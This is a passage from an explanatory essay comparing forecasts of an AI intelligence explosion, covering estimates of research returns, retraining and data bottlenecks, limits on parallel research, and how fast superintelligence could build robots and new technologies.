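Ho and Whitfill extended this work to language models in November 2025. Using the number of published papers as the research input, they got a central estimate of r even higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, with a 90% interval that also lay above 1. They didn't treat this as good evidence for an explosion, because they thought the number of papers was a poor measure of research. It leaves out people at AI companies who train models without publishing, as well as ideas from other fields. For example, the transformer's residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, came largely from computer vision.

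They then tried a measure based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency for language models roughly tripled each year. They gave compute about two thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

This measure has a gap too, because it omits research done elsewhere that OpenAI benefits from. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would lower the growth of the input and raise r. The calculation also divides one growth rate by another, the method that was off by a factor of three for chess. That method works only if software has improved at a constant rate, and Ho and Whitfill considered the evidence for that quite weak. Reasoning models, which work through a problem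 step by step before answering, may have sped up progress.

Adjusting for a fixed stock of chips changes the result much more, because extra AI researchers then increase only the labour part of the research input. If compute has two thirds of the weight and labour one third, every estimate of r has to be divided by about three. Ho and Whitfill found that this puts all of their estimates below 1, including the one based on OpenAI, which drops to about 0.3. The adjustment assumes that ρ is zero. If ρ is negative, the shortage of compute could prevent an explosion whatever the value of r.

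The AI Futures Project's model avoids this reduction by treating taste as a multiplier on every experiment. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, an AI that is twice as productive counts as two workers, and most of the benefit is lost for lack of chips. This difference largely explains why the two approaches can start from similar history and disagree about an explosion. It also makes m more important, because the argument for an explosion on fixed chips now relies on better judgement rather than more AI researchers.

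Ho and Whitfill also questioned applying Jones's equation to an intelligence explosion. It describes an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas research input in an explosion would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also sets no firm limit on parallel research, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make almost unlimited progress immediately. They pointed out that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a prominent AI researcher, couldn't do this in five minutes, since experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

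Trammell proposed a version of the equation in which the current quality of software limits how much a sudden increase in research can achieve. This version fits the intuition better but is harder to estimate. The December 2025 model reduces the problem differently, by giving diminishing returns to extra coders and making experiments depend on compute. But a very large jump in research taste could still produce an equally large jump in the pace of progress, even though discoveries would have no more time to build on one another.

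Another difficulty is that most such models describe AIs becoming more numerous, while people who talk about an intelligence explosion usually mean AIs becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill write that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. Nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much smarter researcher is worth. If intelligence is extremely valuable in research, the true returns could be much higher than the estimates. But if research output is measured as intelligence rather than effective compute, it has plausibly grown much more slowly, which would make the returns lower. The AI Futures Project tries to account for the value of smarter researchers by focusing on taste, but it relies on surveys and comparisons to other skills because direct measurements are missing.

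### Which experiments would help

Ho and Whitfill thought that researchers had already got most of what they could from theory and from statistics on messy historical data. They proposed controlled experiments in two areas:

- How much software progress comes from better data. Analyses of published papers can't vary the algorithms and the training data separately, but an experiment can. If most of the gains came from data, an explosion would seem less likely to them, although AI might also learn to produce better data.
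- How much progress depends on compute. An AI company could give different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Researchers could also test how reliably algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

They didn't expect this to resolve the debate. The second kind of test may require a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which few organisations can afford. The results would also have to go into a model of the explosion, which could itself be wrong. They also saw some value in historical work, such as checking whether advances come mostly from companies with a lot of compute or from the same few researchers.

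The AI Futures Project's closest thing to a reply was its December post, six weeks later. In it, Kokotajlo called the intelligence explosion a "very poorly understood phenomenon" and trusted the new model less on takeoff than on timelines, though he thought it was the best available. He expected little new evidence about takeoff in the following year, and thought disagreements about how to model it mattered more at this stage than evidence about particular numbers. He also wanted to examine further whether research that has to happen in sequence would slow takeoff, which is close to Ho and Whitfill's objection about parallel work. He shared many of their doubts about the models but put less hope in measurement, at least in the short term.

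Lifland was keener on measurement, particularly of research taste. He told AXRP that the chance of a fast explosion depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as it becomes more capable, and that essentially nobody had studied this publicly. He suggested testing how well AIs predict experimental results or come up with research ideas. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* thought some existing studies already came close to such tests, and read them as showing that models from about a year earlier had roughly the taste of a PhD student at a top university. Researchers have since begun comparing models with human experts at judging research proposals.

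Tests like these could estimate m much more directly than the current method. Researchers could give the same set of proposed experiments to a series of models trained with increasing amounts of effective compute, and measure how much more valuable the experiments the models choose become. The models already exist, so this wouldn't require a new frontier training run. And since the outcome of an experiment shows whether the prediction was right, the test could still work after AIs surpass the best human researchers.

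## Whether new methods and data can be put to use within months

A better training method doesn't improve a company's AI until the company trains a model with it. The calculation behind *AI 2027* left out this delay, and its last step, from the superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, took about two months. In 2025, a leading company needed about three months just to train one model. Companies also need training data for whatever their AI can't yet do, and some research can't start until earlier research has finished. Any of these could slow takeoff even if AIs had good ideas very quickly.

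### The time it takes to retrain

In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025), Davidson estimated how much retraining would slow software progress. He began by estimating how many times software efficiency must double before the pace of software progress doubles. His rough median was five, which means that m exceeds β by 0.2 in the AI Futures Project's notation.

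A company that wants to improve its AI twice as fast must also halve the length of its training runs. It can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the compute. The pace of improvement then doubles after six doublings of efficiency rather than five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. The extra doubling matters more when progress accelerates quickly. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise have been enough, the company needs two, and acceleration takes twice as long.

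This estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. Davidson also built a toy model in which a company has had no time to do so, because AI takes over AI research suddenly. At that point, the company has just spent 100 days training its best model, and software is already improving about ten times faster than in 2025. The company then uses half its compute for research and half to keep training its best model with whatever methods it has found. After 60 days, the AI model's effective training compute has grown by only 60%, because the new training is added to 100 days of training with the old methods. After 200 days, it has grown 13-fold.

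The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity in the toy model, where no physical limit stops it earlier.

| Doublings of efficiency before the pace doubles | No retraining | Training runs start at 100 days | Training runs start at 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

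With 100-day runs, retraining makes the explosion about three times as long in every row, so the toy model doesn't support the idea that retraining slows fast takeoffs proportionally more. Retraining does make very short explosions rare. Davidson concluded that an explosion in under ten months was unlikely unless companies had already cut their training runs to a month or less. He left out improvements that don't require a new model, such as better scaffolding or more efficient ways to run the AI, and thought these might still allow a very fast takeoff. Erdil made a stricter version of the toy model, in which the company has to train each new AI model from scratch.

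Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model left out retraining, so each gain in software efficiency immediately made the simulated AIs more capable. The model described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* simulates the leading company's training run, so a new method helps only once the company has trained with it. Lifland and his co-authors wrote that this change led to "a somewhat slower takeoff" and made very fast takeoffs less likely. They showed the size of the effect only in charts.

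Davidson's estimates would suggest a modest effect. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI gradually speeds up research for years before it can do all of the work, which gives companies time to shorten their training runs. Many of the simulated takeoffs also last for years, so a three-month delay makes little difference to them.

The AI Futures Project said the idea for the change came from its research for *AI 2040: Plan A*, its policy scenario. It didn't present the change as a concession to Epoch, although Erdil had been working on the same problem 17 months earlier. Simulating the training run also lets the project estimate how much a policy would slow AI by reducing the compute available for development.

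### What software progress consists of

Takeoff forecasts extrapolate from past software progress, so it matters where that progress came from. In his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho argued that researchers had probably misunderstood that progress. His best guess was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Published estimates ranged from 1.1 to 300, including their error bars. He had little confidence in any of them, including his own earlier one, which assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill had pointed out that without this assumption, growth could be as much as nine times slower.

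Tenfold progress a year is hard to explain with new algorithms alone. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho thought the two designs were too similar to account for a gain that large, and considered two other explanations.

Of the two, he found better data more helpful for recent progress. Companies used to train models on almost unfiltered web pages. They now filter those pages heavily and add synthetic data, which is written by AI. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, so the full saving is smaller.

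The other explanation is that some algorithms help more as training runs grow. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older kind of network at 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Ho noted that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, and that it implies progress of only 2.23 times a year, well below his own guess. This explanation also could not easily account for AI's continued improvement over the previous year, when training compute hardly grew.

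These findings push the chance of a software intelligence explosion in opposite directions. If software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold, earlier studies underestimated the returns to research, r. Correcting the estimate based on OpenAI, which assumed that efficiency triples every year, roughly doubles r, from 0.96 to 2.0. Dividing by three to allow for a fixed stock of chips lowers it to 0.67, still below the threshold of 1. If much of the progress came from larger training runs, r should be even lower, because a company with no new chips couldn't repeat those gains.

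Ho now thought an explosion less likely than before, but he didn't think the bottlenecks were strong enough to rule one out. He gave about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year once AI automates AI research. Davidson, one of the best-known defenders of the idea of an explosion, had given 10–40% for nearly the same event a year earlier. Ho is an Epoch researcher who leans against an explosion, yet the two barely disagree on this question.

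Ho also noted that larger training runs need more chips but better data might not, so AIs could perhaps produce an intelligence explosion just by building better training tasks. The more past progress came from better data, the weaker the case that a shortage of training compute would prevent an explosion.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, replied in November to the argument about scale. He agreed that it counts against an explosion but thought the effect was small, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months and their training runs don't grow enough in that time to inflate the result much. This is a guess about what companies do internally, and he asked them to publish the data that would settle it. The argument about scale still applies to estimates that outside researchers have made by comparing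 models released many years apart.

### Separating data from model design

Patel and his co-author Han ran an experiment in 2026 that addressed Ho's question directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public recipe for building and training a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text, and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests.

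At the largest size tested, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters use for software progress, the newer text contributed about two thirds of the combined gain.

The 2025 recipe and text together were only about 15 times as efficient as those of 2019, a gain of 1.57 times a year, although the two separate gains multiply to 44. Patel and Han found that the effects of recipe and text on test scores mostly add up, but that doesn't imply that the savings in compute will multiply. The combined gain is also far below Ho's estimates, partly because small models can't benefit from methods that help only at scale.

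The small size of the models is the main reason for caution. The largest training runs used 10^19 operations, only about three times as many as the original 2017 transformer. Small models need carefully chosen text because they can't absorb much, while large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. The measure also undervalues research on model design, much of which has made it possible to train large models without the process breaking down. Some results were odd, such as a newer recipe doing worse than GPT-2's at the largest size, which could be noise in the tests.

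The experiment covered only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han thought that most recent gains had come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They also didn't test synthetic data. Nearly all their collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and the gains from selecting better from a fixed supply are limited.

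They had no particular reason to think the supply was running out. More recent evidence suggests that any shortage isn't yet slowing pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of how well its models predict a fixed sample of its own code after pretraining. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The data can't show whether the cause was better text, better methods or more compute. The measure also leaves out everything a model learns through reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer noted in December (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

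Even if data did drive most of the progress, automated research wouldn't necessarily be slower. Greenblatt pointed out that many past improvements in data were of a kind that AI researchers could find by trial and error, training small models on different selections of text and comparing the results. An AI workforce could run a great many of these experiments.

### Data better than people can produce

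The problem is harder once AIs are better than the people who wrote their training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) covers this in the most detail. Its author thanks people from both sides for comments, including Ho and Trammell from Epoch and Lifland and Halstead from the AI Futures Project.

The essay argues that an explosion would not need ever more data. Software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. But the essay accepts that two other problems would slow an explosion down.

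One obstacle is a limit on data quality. Companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. These methods capture skills that people already have, so to surpass people, AIs will have to create better examples than any that exist. They can do so by thinking for a long time about each example, or by setting themselves problems whose answers are easier to check than to find, but both approaches take compute that the company could have used for research.

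The other problem is what Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's AIs understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles and programs that explain or use it. When an AI invents a replacement, the only material about it will be what the AI writes. Current AIs need far more examples than people do to learn something new, so the AI could match human researchers at using the old methods but fall behind them at using the ones it invented. It would have to write a huge and varied set of examples for its successors, or find a way to learn from fewer.

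Forethought argues that neither problem would stop progress from accelerating, because each lengthens every stage by about the same proportion. For example, if three successive improvements that would have taken six, four and three months each took 50% longer, they would take nine, six and four and a half months. The author would be surprised if data problems made a software explosion take more than twice as long. Doubling the 13 months forecast in *AI 2027* gives a little over two years. If retraining also tripled that, as in Davidson's toy model, the total would be six and a half years, although a company facing such delays would have a strong reason to shorten its training runs first.

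The conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. For training compute, the essay grants that if software progress would have been half as fast without growing training runs, the estimate of r should be halved, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. The same reasoning could apply to data. Suppose that two thirds of past progress came from data, as in Patel and Han's experiment, and that half of those gains came from human expertise that AIs will eventually exhaust. A third of past progress then couldn't continue, r would fall by a third, and any estimate below 1.5 would drop below the threshold of 1. Forethought answers that AIs will find new sources of good data as they improve, and that companies are already near the human ceiling in many areas without an obvious slowdown. The lack of an obvious slowdown somewhat supports its view, but reinforcement learning has so far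 relied heavily on tasks and software that people built.

Forethought also answers Erdil's argument that AI must learn most jobs by doing them. A learning method usually transfers well to new work, even though a trained model may not. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, used one method to master both chess and Go. An intelligence explosion inside a data centre could produce a method that learns as efficiently as people do, and the company would need only as much experience of a job as a person needs to learn it. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, they would supply more than 300 years of experience.

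Even this optimistic plan, which needs four months of recording, is too slow for the last step in *AI 2027*. The forecast allows two months for an AI that excels at AI research to surpass people at everything else. That would require the company to start collecting data well before those two months begin, or the AI to learn most of what it needs from existing text. Forethought expects AI to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion, provided companies agree to share their data.

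Lifland expects data to matter somewhat. The AI Futures Project's model doesn't represent data separately and in effect assumes that it improves in proportion to algorithms. In August 2026, Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen his timelines to the Automated Coder "a bit", at least if synthetic data turns out to be hard to rely on. He forecasts a faster takeoff after that point than the model does, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

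### Research that has to happen in sequence

A company that doubles its factories can make at least twice as many robots, but if it doubles its researchers, they may just make the same discovery twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, starts from this difference. Extra researchers help only if a company can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

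The usual growth models set no limit on how much research can usefully go on at once, as Ho and Whitfill had already objected. Trammell, Epoch's head of economics, therefore adds a quantity he calls parallelization technology, which is whatever lets more research go on at once, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The amount of useful research at any moment is limited by the number of researchers or the number the technology can keep usefully busy, whichever is smaller. If a company's AI workforce doubled every month while the usable number doubled every two months, the workforce would be 4,096 times as large after a year, but the company could use only 64 times as many researchers as at the start.

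Whether an explosion follows depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth of the research workforce, the standard models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising.

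Trammell sees two reasons for a limit in AI research. Some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. If a discovery takes ten two-week experiments, and each depends on the one before, it takes 20 weeks however many AIs work on it. Trying every possibility at once is hopeless, because a model with 10 trillion parameters has so many possible settings that storing them all would take a structure far larger than the observable universe.

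The other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to try next. Trammell expects AIs to be much better at this than people, since they can share code and records without years of training. He thinks replacing human researchers with AIs could greatly improve coordination once. But a workforce that keeps growing would eventually reach the new, higher limit too.

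The argument is weaker against the AI Futures Project than against models based on the number of researchers. Trammell himself cites the project's model when he lists better research taste as one way automation could speed up research without adding researchers. Taste can also shorten a sequence of experiments, because a researcher with better judgement may need four where another needs ten, but that researcher still has to wait for those four.

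Trammell doesn't claim that limits on parallelization will necessarily delay an explosion. Researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization improves, and they can't infer it from estimates of r, because human researchers have rarely been numerous enough to reach the limit. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, such as speeding up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT, to see at what group size extra agents stop helping. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how far the limit moves. In the paper behind the essay, he also proposes studying past improvements to NanoGPT to see which ones researchers could have found at the same time and which depended on earlier ones.

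Halstead made a cruder allowance for the same kind of delay in August 2026, when he forecast the time from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. He worried that real research has many more interacting steps than the AI Futures Project's model, and gave retraining time as an example of something the team had missed. He therefore gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum takeoff.

The six-month minimum changes only a quarter of the simulations that would otherwise have been faster than six months. If 20% of takeoffs were that fast without it, 15% still would be. Unlike the minimum, Trammell's limit could apply at any speed and could turn an explosion into steady growth.

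Halstead made a larger change to slow takeoffs, which he shortened. Because the model leaves out the automation of chip research and production, he gave each simulation an equal chance of being capped at two, five or ten years, or not capped at all. A takeoff that would have lasted seven years therefore has a 50% chance of being cut to five years or less, while one that would have lasted two months has only a 25% chance of being extended to six months. He evidently thought the model's slowest takeoffs were less realistic than its fastest ones.

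## How much greater intelligence can achieve outside AI research

A superintelligence may not yet have built anything when takeoff ends. How soon it would change the world outside the data centre depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more someone can achieve by being smarter with the same other resources.

People who expect superintelligence to transform the world within a few years usually believe that minds far above the human level are possible, that such minds would make discoveries much faster than people do, and that they could quickly turn those discoveries into factories and robots. A one-year takeoff from automated AI research to superintelligence requires that such minds be possible, but it requires fast discovery only in AI research, and it doesn't require new factories. Someone can therefore expect such a takeoff and still think a robot economy would take decades.

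Denain and Ho come close to this position in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). They find it "actually quite plausible" that AIs would far surpass human experts soon after taking over AI research. That doesn't mean they think it likely, and five months earlier Ho had given about a 15% chance to a software explosion after that point. But they question the next step. Cotra, for example, expects a civilisation of superhuman AIs to develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Denain and Ho reply that this assumes a shortage of brilliant workers is the main thing holding such technologies back.

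Erdil and Besiroglu hold nearly the opposite views. Introducing their episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that they reject the intelligence explosion but believe the economy will double every year or two. They expect that growth to come from broad automation, so it doesn't depend on AI far smarter than humans.

### Sevilla and Edelman's most likely future

On an Epoch AI podcast in September 2025, Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, and Yafah Edelman, its head of data and trends, described the single most likely course of events up to 2040 by extending current trends. Sevilla's median dates were later, possibly by a decade, because he saw more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up.

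In their account, the largest training runs grow about a thousandfold by 2030, and AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Sevilla thought this could raise American economic growth from 2% a year to 4%. After that, there are two possibilities. In the first, expansion slows radically because each increase in scale takes longer to build and investors want to see returns first. Edelman's rule of thumb was that each further tenfold increase in infrastructure takes a year longer than the one before. In the second, automation raises growth, and the extra output pays for more AI.

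Edelman and Sevilla expected that, if progress continued, AI would do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people by about 2034 or 2035, though Edelman's 90% range ran from 2027 to at least 2045. They thought economic growth could then reach about 10% a year. Sevilla doubted it could go much higher without robots, because Americans spend only about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do remotely.

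Even 10% annual growth is hard to get from his numbers. Another of his rules of thumb is that automating 1% of all tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. Automating 30% of tasks evenly over a decade would therefore add three points a year, bringing annual growth to about 5%. Growth of 10% would require automating all the remote tasks in under four years, unless the AIs also did far more of this work than people had done, or did it better.

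Edelman thought companies might suddenly have 1,000 times as many researchers, and first suggested that this could bring a decade or two of progress in a short time. After Sevilla objected, Edelman settled on something like three years of progress per year on average, with a few fields moving much faster. Sevilla found a threefold acceleration believable, which would bring as much technological change in ten years as the world had seen since 1995.

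They disagreed more about what comes afterwards. Sevilla thought the most important question was how quickly companies could build robots. Edelman thought the returns to intelligence mattered more, because all their estimates were based on people. The top 1% of researchers may not transform a field, but that is weak evidence of what minds well beyond anyone alive could do. Sevilla suggested imagining that everyone on Earth was as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. He guessed that the world would move perhaps twice as fast, not 100 times as fast. Edelman shared that best guess but was unsure how much the gains would feed back into better AI.

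The podcast comes close to *AI 2027* on that uncertainty. Both speakers thought software progress probably depends on large experiments. But one of them, apparently Edelman, said that if it doesn't, superintelligence would follow almost immediately after AI automates AI research, the ending of *AI 2027* would look "basically correct", and the world would be hard to recognise within a year. So at least one senior Epoch researcher thinks a fast enough takeoff would cause the physical changes, which Denain and Ho don't take for granted.

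### Kokotajlo's robot economy

Kokotajlo expects AI companies to automate their own research first, so he thinks most people will still be doing their usual jobs when superintelligence arrives. He expects the AIs to need robots then, whether to make money, win an arms race or do without humans. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that his team guessed how fast the economy would change by looking at how quickly economies had changed under great political pressure, chiefly during the Second World War. They assumed that superintelligences could manage such a change about five times faster.

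In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, AIs are making a million robots a month about a year after they set out to build them. Alexander told Patel that a company with superintelligence could buy car factories and convert them, and that the team had checked the timeline against the fastest such conversion they could find. This was the American switch from cars to bombers, which took about three years from the decision until the factories were producing a bomber an hour. The people in charge made many silly mistakes, so Alexander thought superintelligences might convert factories three times faster, in about a year. Kokotajlo's factor of five would give about seven months.

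Patel objected that humanoid robots are much more complicated than wartime bombers. Alexander answered that modern car factories are also much more sophisticated than the bomber factories were. That helps with assembly, but a converted factory can make robots only as fast as its suppliers deliver parts. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) therefore estimates robot production from component supply, factory construction times, and earlier examples of rapid growth.

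The factor of five rests on an argument about human ability. Kokotajlo pointed out that the best industrialists seem much better than merely good ones, just as good ones are better than average. If people were close to the limit of ability, the top performers would be about equally good. He suggested that if Elon Musk can build up an industry twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk.

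The argument gives some reason to think there is room above the human range, but it is a poor measure of the returns to intelligence because Musk's companies also had money, skilled staff and some luck. Alexander gave a better reason to expect a gain. Musk can personally attend to only a few of the 10,000 parts in a rocket's supply chain, whereas a separate copy of a superintelligence could work on each part full-time. That would be an advantage even if the copies were no cleverer than Musk. Patel replied that SpaceX still needed two decades of experiments, many of which failed in ways nobody had expected.

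When the 80,000 Hours interviewer raised regulation, lobbying and people's slowness to adopt new technology, Kokotajlo said these would slow the transition "enormously", which was why it took a whole year in the scenario. He argued that wartime examples already include such delays. To change his mind, a critic would have to name a specific obstacle that superintelligence couldn't get past faster. People had suggested shortages of particular minerals, but he found none came close to being serious enough.

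This is a fair answer to a general complaint about bottlenecks if the wartime comparison holds. For it to hold, governments would have to waive rules and redirect industry as they did in the 1940s. Kokotajlo thinks competition with China would persuade them to, though he accepts that an international agreement could slow everything down. Superintelligence would also have to shorten every kind of delay by about the same factor, but it might shorten planning a hundredfold and hardly speed up the construction of a new mine.

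Edelman and Sevilla's robot timeline is closer to Kokotajlo's than their dates suggest. Edelman supposed that a useful robot costs $100,000. A company could spend $100 billion on a million of them, see that they worked, and then spend $10 trillion on 100 million. She thought this could take three years from the first 10,000 robots. At the same price, *AI 2027*'s million robots a month would cost $1.2 trillion a year. If production then doubled every six months, the total would reach 100 million in a little under two years, or almost three years after the AIs first wanted robots. The forecasts differ mainly in when those years begin, which for Sevilla and Edelman is 2035.

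They also discussed a shortcut that Kokotajlo relies on, in which AI watches untrained workers through their phones and tells them what to do. Edelman thought this could bring billions of people into skilled manufacturing. Sevilla guessed it might raise robot production by 50% but not much more, because the new workers would still have to share the existing machines.

### From robots to a Dyson sphere

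Once robots do most of the work of building robots, Kokotajlo sees no obvious limit for a long time. Grass doubles in a few weeks with little more than sunlight and water, so he argues a collection of machines could in principle do the same. Algae double in hours, though he allows that this may be easier for very small things. He treats these doubling times as upper limits on the speed of growth, which a robot economy would approach only gradually.

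In Epoch AI's essay on futurism, Denain and Ho discuss the same kind of argument, using fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. They accept that it proves physical things can double that fast, but consider it weak evidence about AI because anyone can choose a different comparison. They give more credit to Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in weeks. His result supports Kokotajlo's upper limit using engineering instead of biology, but it assumes the robots already exist.

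How soon a Dyson sphere could be built depends heavily on the doubling time. Sevilla estimated that the Sun puts out about 14 orders of magnitude more energy than the world now uses, a gap of between 46 and 47 doublings.

| Growth in energy use | Time to match the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| 3% a year, roughly today's rate | 1,100 years |
| 10% a year, Sevilla and Edelman's growth rate for 2035 | 340 years |
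| 30% a year, their threshold for explosive growth | 120 years |
| Doubling every year, the fast end of Erdil and Besiroglu's range | 47 years |
| Doubling every three weeks, like Kokotajlo's grass | 2.7 years |

The table assumes that energy use grows as fast as the economy and that each rate stays constant, neither of which is likely. Still, even an economy that doubles every year would be decades from a Dyson sphere. Edelman suggested that building one might take five years or less after robots become plentiful, which would require a doubling about every 39 days from the start. Sevilla expected something to stop growth from reaching 100 times today's rate, just as something stopped growth in the richest economies from accelerating in the twentieth century. Edelman thought that pause might be a brief interruption in a much longer acceleration.

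Denain and Ho propose replacing such guesses with studies of particular technologies. A researcher would choose one technology, define it precisely, state what the AIs can do and how many there are, and then estimate how long those AIs would need to develop it. Economic growth isn't a good substitute, because we couldn't tell from a hundredfold increase in world output whether anyone could build molecular nanotechnology.

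Denain and Ho give examples in which this kind of analysis worked. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space and gunpowder couldn't, 41 years before a rocket got there. Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites about 19 years in advance. Denain and Ho admit that they picked successes, and that a list including the failures might look much worse. Both successes also showed only that something was possible, while the dispute with Cotra and Kokotajlo is about how long it would take.

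Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, so Denain and Ho suggest studying what a billion AIs could do if they were only as good as top human experts, the level the AI Futures Project calls TED-AI. If those AIs could build nanotechnology in a few years, smarter ones could too. If they would need 30 years, a superintelligence might still find a quicker way, and the two sides would be back to arguing about how much extra intelligence helps. But they would at least know which step the superintelligence had to shorten.

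### Whether intelligence can replace experience

Patel raised the strongest doubts about how much greater intelligence helps with Kokotajlo and colleagues, drawing on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. European explorers could starve in Australia while surrounded by food, because they lacked what the local people had learned over thousands of years. On this view, most human achievement comes from trying things and passing on the results, and being clever adds fairly little.

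Alexander thought the comparison was unfair to the explorers, whose rivals had a head start of about 50,000 years. He said a team of modern ethnobotanists could find out far more quickly which plants were safe, and that superintelligences would also learn more from each example and share every lesson among hundreds of thousands of copies.

The ethnobotanists show that people can catch up without repeating the whole of history. But they would arrive with laboratories and several centuries of chemistry, so they differ from the explorers in knowledge as much as in method. AIs would have the same advantage wherever humans have already written down what they know, but not for technologies that nobody has built. Patel made this point about nanobots, arguing that China could grow quickly by copying Western technology, but AIs would have nobody to copy a nanobot from.

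Kokotajlo accepts that superintelligences would have to learn by doing, and he rejected the older idea that an AI could email designs to a laboratory and soon have working nanotechnology. He claimed that a million minds could gain the necessary experience quickly if they thought 50 to 100 times faster than people and learned more from each experiment than the best human would. Of these advantages, only learning more from each experiment comes from greater intelligence rather than from greater numbers or speed.

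Sevilla doubted that the advantage in learning could grow very large, because he thought there was a limit to how good a choice of experiment can be. Once a million scientists have worked on the design, the best one is probably something that others would recognise as sensible, not a stroke of genius that no human could follow. Kokotajlo disagreed, pointing to small AI startups with a clear vision and a few excellent researchers that have repeatedly overtaken large companies able to run far more experiments. This is good evidence that judgement can make up for fewer experiments in software, where a failed attempt uses some computing time, but weaker evidence that it can do so in chemistry or manufacturing.

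Edelman's answer was to run the experiments at the same time. If each one gives a few bits of information, she argued, a million at once could be worth six or seven in a row. One way to reach that number is to start with the roughly 20 bits needed to pick the best of a million options. At three bits per experiment, a researcher working step by step would need about seven experiments. Replacing those seven steps with a million simultaneous experiments could be a bargain for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would speed up progress by far less than a factor of a million. Sevilla thought that improving a machine usually means building a version, watching people use it and then building the next.

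By the end of this discussion, Patel and his guests disagreed mainly about timing. Kokotajlo asked when the robot economy could carry on without humans if superintelligence existed in early 2028 and the American government was eager to use it. Patel guessed about 2040, while Kokotajlo thought it could plausibly take about a year. Kokotajlo was much less sure how long it would take to get from a self-sufficient robot economy to nanobots and cures for cancer, and said that the scenario would hardly change if nanobots took 100 years. Alexander gave only a 20% chance that events would go as fast as in *AI 2027*.

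### One drug in three steps

Suppose a new drug takes people ten years: three to understand the disease and design the molecule, six to test it in laboratories, animals and patients, and one to build the production line. These figures are invented, and real projects vary a great deal, but they show where in the process each position makes a difference.

| Assumption | Thinking | Experiments | Construction | Total |
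|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 3 years | 6 years | 1 year | 10 years |
| AI thinks 100 times faster | 0.03 | 6 | 1 | 7.0 |
| It also needs a fifth as much testing | 0.03 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |
| It also builds five times faster | 0.03 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| The same, but one patient trial has to last two years | 0.03 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

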